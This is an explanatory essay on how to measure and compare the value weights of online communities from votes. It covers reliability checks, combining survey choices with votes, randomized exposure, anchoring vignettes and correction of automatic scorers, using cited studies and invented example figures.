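When a platform changes its members' values, an analyst will find it hard to separate the change in the platform from the change in values. This influence can also make a weight look well established. A forum's recommender might overestimate its members' interest in jokes, show them more jokes, and gradually make the estimate true. To detect this, a platform could give a random group of members a feed that ignores the inferred weights, and after some months ask both groups to vote on the same set of comments. Using the same comments ensures that any difference in weights doesn't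 come from what each group happened to see that day.

### Measuring the reliability of a weight

Researchers can measure much of this instability with data they already have. The simplest check is to split each community's threads randomly into two halves, fit the weights to each half, and correlate the two sets across communities. Whole threads should go into one half or the other, since votes in the same thread share a context. Each half has only half the data, so the correlation $r$ understates the reliability of the full weight, which is about

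$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

A correlation of 0.60 between halves implies a reliability of 0.75. For a model like PrefPalette, researchers should also train on each half from a different random starting point, so that the reliability estimate accounts for variation between training runs.

Repeating the measurement every few months helps show how much the weights change. If the reliability is 0.75 in each period and weights fitted a year apart correlate at 0.60, the underlying weights correlate at $0.60/0.75 = 0.80$. Noise accounts for the difference between 0.80 and 0.60, just as it accounts for most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation in the Dutch survey.

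A split-half check has a blind spot, however, because both halves come from the same period and the same mix of topics. The German study divided variation into differences between people and changes within them, and a study of weights can make a finer division. The analyst fits a humor weight for each community, separately for threads about work, family, money and health, and in each of several periods. She then estimates how much of the variance comes from each source. Here are some invented results for 60 communities:

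| Source of variation in the humor weight | Variance |
|---|---|
| Lasting differences between communities | 0.10 |
| Differences between communities that depend on the topic | 0.12 |
| Differences between communities that depend on the period | 0.03 |
| Sampling error | 0.15 |

Changes that affect every community equally don't appear in the table, because they leave the differences between communities as they were. If the analyst averages over $n_t$ topics and $n_p$ periods, the share of the variance that reflects lasting differences is

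$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.12/n_t + 0.03/n_p + 0.15/(n_t n_p)}.$$

With one topic and one period, the share is 0.25. A split-half check on the same data would give a higher reliability, about 0.63, because it counts differences that depend on the topic or the period as if they were lasting. Four periods of the same topic would raise the share to 0.38, four topics in one period to 0.51, and four of each to 0.68. In this example, an analyst who wants to know how much a community generally likes humor learns more from new kinds of thread than from more months of the same kind.

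Li and colleagues' data would already support part of such a study. They include about 10,000 dated pairs of comments per community, from every month of 2022. Each quarter would contain roughly 2,500 pairs, enough to estimate a simple logit weight to within about 0.08 for an attribute that varies as much as humor does in our examples.

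## What study design would make the weights comparable?

More votes make a weight more precise. But to compare the advice and comedy communities, an analyst also needs data that more votes can't provide: how noisy the voting was, what the feed left out, and how members read the comments they saw. Transport economists, survey researchers and test designers have worked on similar problems for decades, and each of their methods removes one kind of error if a particular assumption holds.

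### Asking the voters to choose again

Ben-Akiva and Morikawa's *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990) fitted one model to both how commuters traveled and how they said they would travel if conditions changed. It found that the stated intentions had predictive value once the model corrected for their biases and errors.

The forum version uses two kinds of choice by the same members: their votes, and their answers to a survey that shows them pairs of comments and asks which they prefer. The same weights enter both models, but each has its own noise:

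$$d_{\text{vote}} = \sum_k w_k(x_{1k}-x_{2k}), \qquad d_{\text{survey}} = \mu\sum_k w_k(x_{1k}-x_{2k}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the noise in votes divided by the noise in survey answers, so it is below 1 when the survey is noisier. The analyst picks the weights and $\mu$ that maximize the sum of the two log-likelihoods. The survey adds information because she chooses which comments to compare. Funny comments on the forum may tend to be short, but in the survey she can pair long jokes with short serious replies to separate the effect of humor from that of brevity.

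She can test whether the weights really are the same with the Swait-Louviere test, using two kinds of choice in place of two groups. Here are two invented outcomes with four attributes. The test then has $K-1 = 3$ degrees of freedom, and a statistic above 7.81 rejects shared weights at the 5 percent level:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, votes alone | −610.2 | −610.2 |
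| Log-likelihood, survey alone | −402.5 | −402.5 |
| Log-likelihood, shared weights | −1,014.9 | −1,021.9 |
| Test statistic | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| $p$ | 0.22 | < 0.001 |

In outcome A, members may well make the same trade-offs when they vote and when they answer. In outcome B, they don't.

Applications to real data have found both equal and unequal weights. Adamowicz, Louviere and Williams (1994), in *Combining Revealed and Stated Preference Methods for Valuing Environmental Amenities*, compared people's actual and hypothetical choices of recreation sites and found equal weights once the model allowed for different noise. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, combined 255 real trips in Japan with 434 survey choices. An hour of business travel was worth about 1,500 yen in the real trips and 400 yen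 in the survey. They didn't report a test of shared weights, but their log-likelihoods give a test statistic of 14.3 with 3 degrees of freedom ($p = 0.003$), which rejects shared weights. The survey choices came only from bus and car passengers, whereas the real trips included rail passengers, so the weights may differ because the two datasets covered different people.

*Stated and Revealed Preferences for Organic and Cloned Milk* (Brooks and Lusk, 2010) avoided this problem by using a year of scanned milk purchases and answers to 16 survey questions from the same 1,052 households. The weight on price was 3.4 times as large in the purchases as in the survey, but the weight on whole milk (compared with skim) was only 1.1 times as large. No single noise ratio can produce both figures, and a statistical test clearly rejected the hypothesis that the two sets of weights differed only by such a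 ratio (test statistic 88.9).

Brooks and Lusk still recommend combining the data, partly because the four weights that both models share correlate at 0.78. With only four weights, chance would produce a correlation that far from zero about one time in five. They also found that the combined model predicted the choices of 500 other households best overall. But there were 16 survey choices for every purchase record, and the model fitted to purchases alone gave a better likelihood for new purchases, so good overall prediction is poor evidence that the weights are the same.

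Rejecting consistency between two sources doesn't show which one is wrong. Azevedo, Herriges and Kling (2000), in *Ask a Hypothetical Question, Get a Valuable Answer?*, compared Iowans' trips to wetlands with the trips they said they would take at higher prices, and repeatedly rejected the hypothesis that the two were consistent. They point out that some economists will blame whichever source they trust less, the survey or the travel data, while others expect the two to disagree and rely on both together.

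Passing the test also doesn't show that both sources are right. Simulations in *Pooling Stated and Revealed Preference Data in the Presence of RP Endogeneity* (Helveston, Feit and Michalek, 2018) showed that the test can miss errors that push both sets of weights the same way. This could happen in the comedy community if the site puts jokes at the top of the page and members also exaggerate how much they like jokes in the survey. The test can also wrongly reject shared weights when many choices come from a few sets of options, as when thousands of people vote in the same popular thread. Of 29 earlier studies reviewed in the paper, only one had considered whether unmeasured attributes were biasing the behavioral weights.

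### From one community to two

Even if both communities pass, $\mu$ compares votes with survey answers only within one community. Suppose the fitted humor weight from votes is 1.0 in the comedy community and 0.5 in the advice community, but the weight from the survey is 0.8 in both. Then $\mu$ is 0.8 for comedy and 1.6 for advice. If survey answers are equally noisy in both communities, the members care equally about humor and the advice community's votes are noisier.

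The analyst still has to assume equal noise, but in the survey rather than in the votes. That is easier to defend because she can give everyone the same questions, payment and time. She could also offer a few cents for choosing one of the comments in each pair and express the humor weight in cents. This cancels the noise but assumes that a cent matters equally to members of both communities.

Survey answers can be useful even when people exaggerate. *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses them to sort people into types, then compares the actual choices of people of the same type. This assumes that the hidden traits behind people's answers are also the ones that link their circumstances to their choices. In data on retirement, survey answers implied that poor health raised the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage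 points. Actual choices implied a smaller effect, and the combined estimate was close to this smaller one.

On a forum, this method could correct for a feed that shows jokes to the people who like them. Suppose half the members love jokes and upvote 80 percent of those they see, while the other half upvote 40 percent. The average across all members is 60 percent. If 90 percent of the members who see jokes are joke lovers, the observed rate is 76 percent. An analyst who can match survey answers to votes can find each type's rate and recover the 60 percent average. If she knows only how many of each type saw jokes and the overall upvote rate, she can only conclude that the average is between 42 and 87 percent.

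### Learning from one unambiguous button

Milli, Belli and Hardt, in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), tried to avoid surveys. They treated whether a Twitter user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and assumed that nobody clicks "See less often" on a notification they value. This click is the *anchor*, which the model uses to estimate how the other actions relate to value.

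As a simplified example, suppose users value half of all notifications, click "See less often" on 1 percent of the total, and never click it on those they value. They then click it on 2 percent of the notifications they don't value. If that rate also holds for unwanted notifications they retweet, and they click it on 0.1 percent of all the notifications they retweet, then 5 percent of the retweeted ones are unwanted ($0.1/2$) and 95 percent are valued.

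The calculation breaks down for actions that people take on the way to the button. Users often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. If they click the button on 3 percent of the notifications they open, the same arithmetic makes 150 percent of them unwanted. The simplest version of the model had this problem, and most of its probabilities of value came out negative (the researchers set them to zero). The full model lets the chance of clicking the button depend on whether the user has opened the notification. These are the estimated probabilities that a user values a notification, given one action:

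| Action | Simplest model | No link from opening to the button | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favorite | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Linger more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

Milli, Belli and Hardt judged the full model by whether these numbers looked reasonable, for example whether a retweet is stronger evidence than a click. This test is weak because they added the link after seeing unreasonable results without it. It is also doubtful that lingering for 20 seconds is better evidence of value than a favorite, since people linger over things that anger or confuse them. To estimate the link, they assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose.

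Milli and colleagues proposed checking the model against users' survey answers but did not do so. In a later audit of Twitter's feed, Milli and other researchers asked users directly which tweets they wanted to see but did not test this model. In 2022, Stray and colleagues still listed feedback from sources other than behavior as an open problem for recommender systems.

The method also requires the analyst to choose the overall share of valued content, and comparisons of strength between groups depend on that choice. Milli, Belli and Hardt say it matters little because it only rescales the results. But if comedy members value 80 percent of what they see and advice members value 50 percent, assuming 50 percent for both erases the difference.

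### Showing both communities the same comments

When two classes take different exams, test designers include some shared questions, called *linking items*, so that they can put the scores on one scale. The analyst could likewise ask both communities to judge the same 200 pairs of comments, with names and vote counts hidden.

Using a shared set of pairs removes differences in what the two forums contain. In the earlier example of scoring error, humor scores had a reliability of 0.9 in the comedy community and 0.6 in the advice community, only because comedy comments varied more in humor. On a shared set of pairs, the reliability would be the same for both, say 0.6. Two communities with a true weight of 1.0 would then both have an estimated weight of 0.6, and the comparison would be correct.

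Linking works only if both communities interpret the comments the same way. "Congratulations on the boat" would be a bad linking item if one community reads it as a joke and the other as a kindness. The analyst can look for such comments by checking whether any wins far more often in one community than its attributes predict. She can drop a few such comments and assume partial invariance, but if most comments show this discrepancy, she has no common scale.

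A survey also takes comments out of the forum, where members follow its norms, so it would help to ask them both which comment in each pair they like more and which one belongs in the community.

With randomized exposure, people still judge comments on the forum itself. The platform reserves a few places in each thread for comments it picks at random, puts them in random order and hides their scores. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if people's options don't depend on who they are, the share who choose an option equals the average of their individual probabilities of choosing it. Random order and hidden scores also remove the effects of position and earlier votes. Milli, Belli and Hardt note that platforms commonly test new algorithms against a random baseline, so some randomized data often exists already.

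The theorem is about average probabilities, not average weights. In the earlier forum with humor weights of 2 and 0, even perfect randomization gives a pooled weight of 0.8, not the average of 1. Randomizing comments also can't restore those that moderators have deleted or make silent members vote.

### Anchoring vignettes

If the two communities use rating scales differently, the survey needs its own correction. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. In their best-known example, Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did. The order reversed once the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the vignettes.

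For the forums, a vignette might describe Dana, who skips threads without jokes but still expects useful answers. Suppose advice forum members rate Dana's concern for humor at 4 out of 5 and comedy forum members rate it at 3. A self-rating of 4 then means "as much as Dana" in the advice forum and "more than Dana" in the comedy forum.

The method assumes that people rate themselves and Dana by the same standard, and that both communities understand the description alike. Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested these assumptions with vignettes about physical and mental functioning among older people in England. They rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject the first for mental functioning. Vignettes about a sense of humor are probably no easier to write. Vignettes seem most useful as a check on the uncorrected ratings, which can't support a comparison that the correction reverses.

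### Correcting the scorer with members' ratings

To correct the attribute scorer, the analyst draws a random sample of pairs from each community and has its own members rate both comments for humor. She then regresses the difference in members' ratings on the difference in automatic scores. If the score is the true level times a constant $c$ plus random error, the slope is

$$b = \frac{c\operatorname{Var}(x)}{c^2\operatorname{Var}(x)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

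A linear regression of approval on the score gives a weight of $bw$, so dividing by $b$ recovers $w$. This corrects for both a stretched scale and random error. When attributes are correlated, the researcher has to regress each attribute's ratings on all the scores. The correction is approximate for a logit model.

Random disagreement among the raters makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. With 300 pairs and accurate average ratings, the margin of error on a slope of 0.6 is about 0.06. The correction assumes that the scorer's errors are unrelated to votes. If a supportiveness scorer detects enthusiasm instead, and enthusiasm wins votes independently of supportiveness, dividing by the slope gives the wrong weight.

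Egami and colleagues (2023) showed that using automatic labels directly can seriously bias a later analysis, even when 80 to 90 percent of the labels are correct. They correct the bias with a smaller set of expert labels. Their guarantee depends on the researcher controlling which texts the experts label, so it doesn't cover comments that happened to have ratings already.

### One study of the two communities

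A single study can combine these methods. The analyst randomly invites people who visited each forum in the past month, including those who never vote, until 500 members of each forum agree to link their survey answers to their voting records. Each member judges the same 20 pairs of comments, some with a few cents attached, and fills in Schwartz's questionnaire with vignettes. Over the next three months, the platform shows some comments at random and records votes, replies and shares in several kinds of thread. Members also rate 300 pairs from each forum for the scorer correction.

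The researcher should set the order of the tests before seeing the data, because an early failure can cause later ones. For example, if the scorer doesn't recognize an advice community's jokes, votes may not match survey choices for that reason alone.

| What the test has to show | What she can still claim if it fails |
|---|---|
| Members' ratings follow the automatic scores in both communities | Comments with high machine scores win more or fewer votes |
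| Weights agree between halves of the data, topics and periods | The weights describe these threads in these months |
| Ordinary and randomized exposure give the same weights | The randomized weights describe the members; the ordinary ones describe members and feed together |
| Votes and survey choices share weights within each community | Members vote one way and choose another way when asked |
| The shared comments, and the different traces, work alike in both communities | Each community has its own ranking of attributes |
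| Survey weights give the same comparison with equal noise assumed and in cents | The communities make similar or different trade-offs, but neither can be said to care more |
| Members with higher weights also score higher on the matching value in the questionnaire | Members have preferences about forum content, which may not be values |

For the last test, she could include the questionnaire answers in the model. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002), in *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, did this for travel, using attitude questions as indicators of hidden attributes that affect people's choices.

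The claim that the comedy community values humor twice as much as the advice community, based on fitted weights of 1.0 and 0.5, could be wrong. If the scorer's slopes are 0.9 for comedy and 0.6 for advice, the corrected weights are 1.11 and 0.83, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.3. If the survey then gives equal weights on the shared pairs, both in cents and with equal noise assumed, the rest of the gap is probably noise in the advice community's votes. The two communities would then care about humor equally.

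### Cost, consent and access

The payments would be modest. At $15 an hour, half an hour from each of 1,000 members costs $7,500. If five members rate each comment in the 600 pairs and spend 20 seconds on each, the ratings add about $500. Getting the platform's cooperation would be harder, because the platform would have to change its feed and release individual votes, and its users would have to put up with some randomly chosen comments.

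Members who vote in a public forum haven't agreed to let researchers link those votes to a questionnaire about their values. In a forum for bereavement or eating disorders, a file linking the two could seriously harm members if it leaked. Moderators can approve recruitment but can't consent for members. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the analyst should check whether the participants' votes give roughly the same weights as the forum's vote totals.

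With the moderators' permission, outside researchers can recruit members, run the survey on shared comments and collect ratings for the scorer correction without the platform's help. A browser extension can record what participants see, as in the Twitter audit, and reorder their feeds. In the European Union, people have a legal right to request their own data from a platform and can share it with researchers.

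Outsiders can't control what everyone else sees, or learn how people who decline to take part have voted. If they have only an anonymous survey and public vote totals, they can't match each person's answers to their votes, and Méango and colleagues' method would at best give them a range like the 42 to 87 percent in the joke example.
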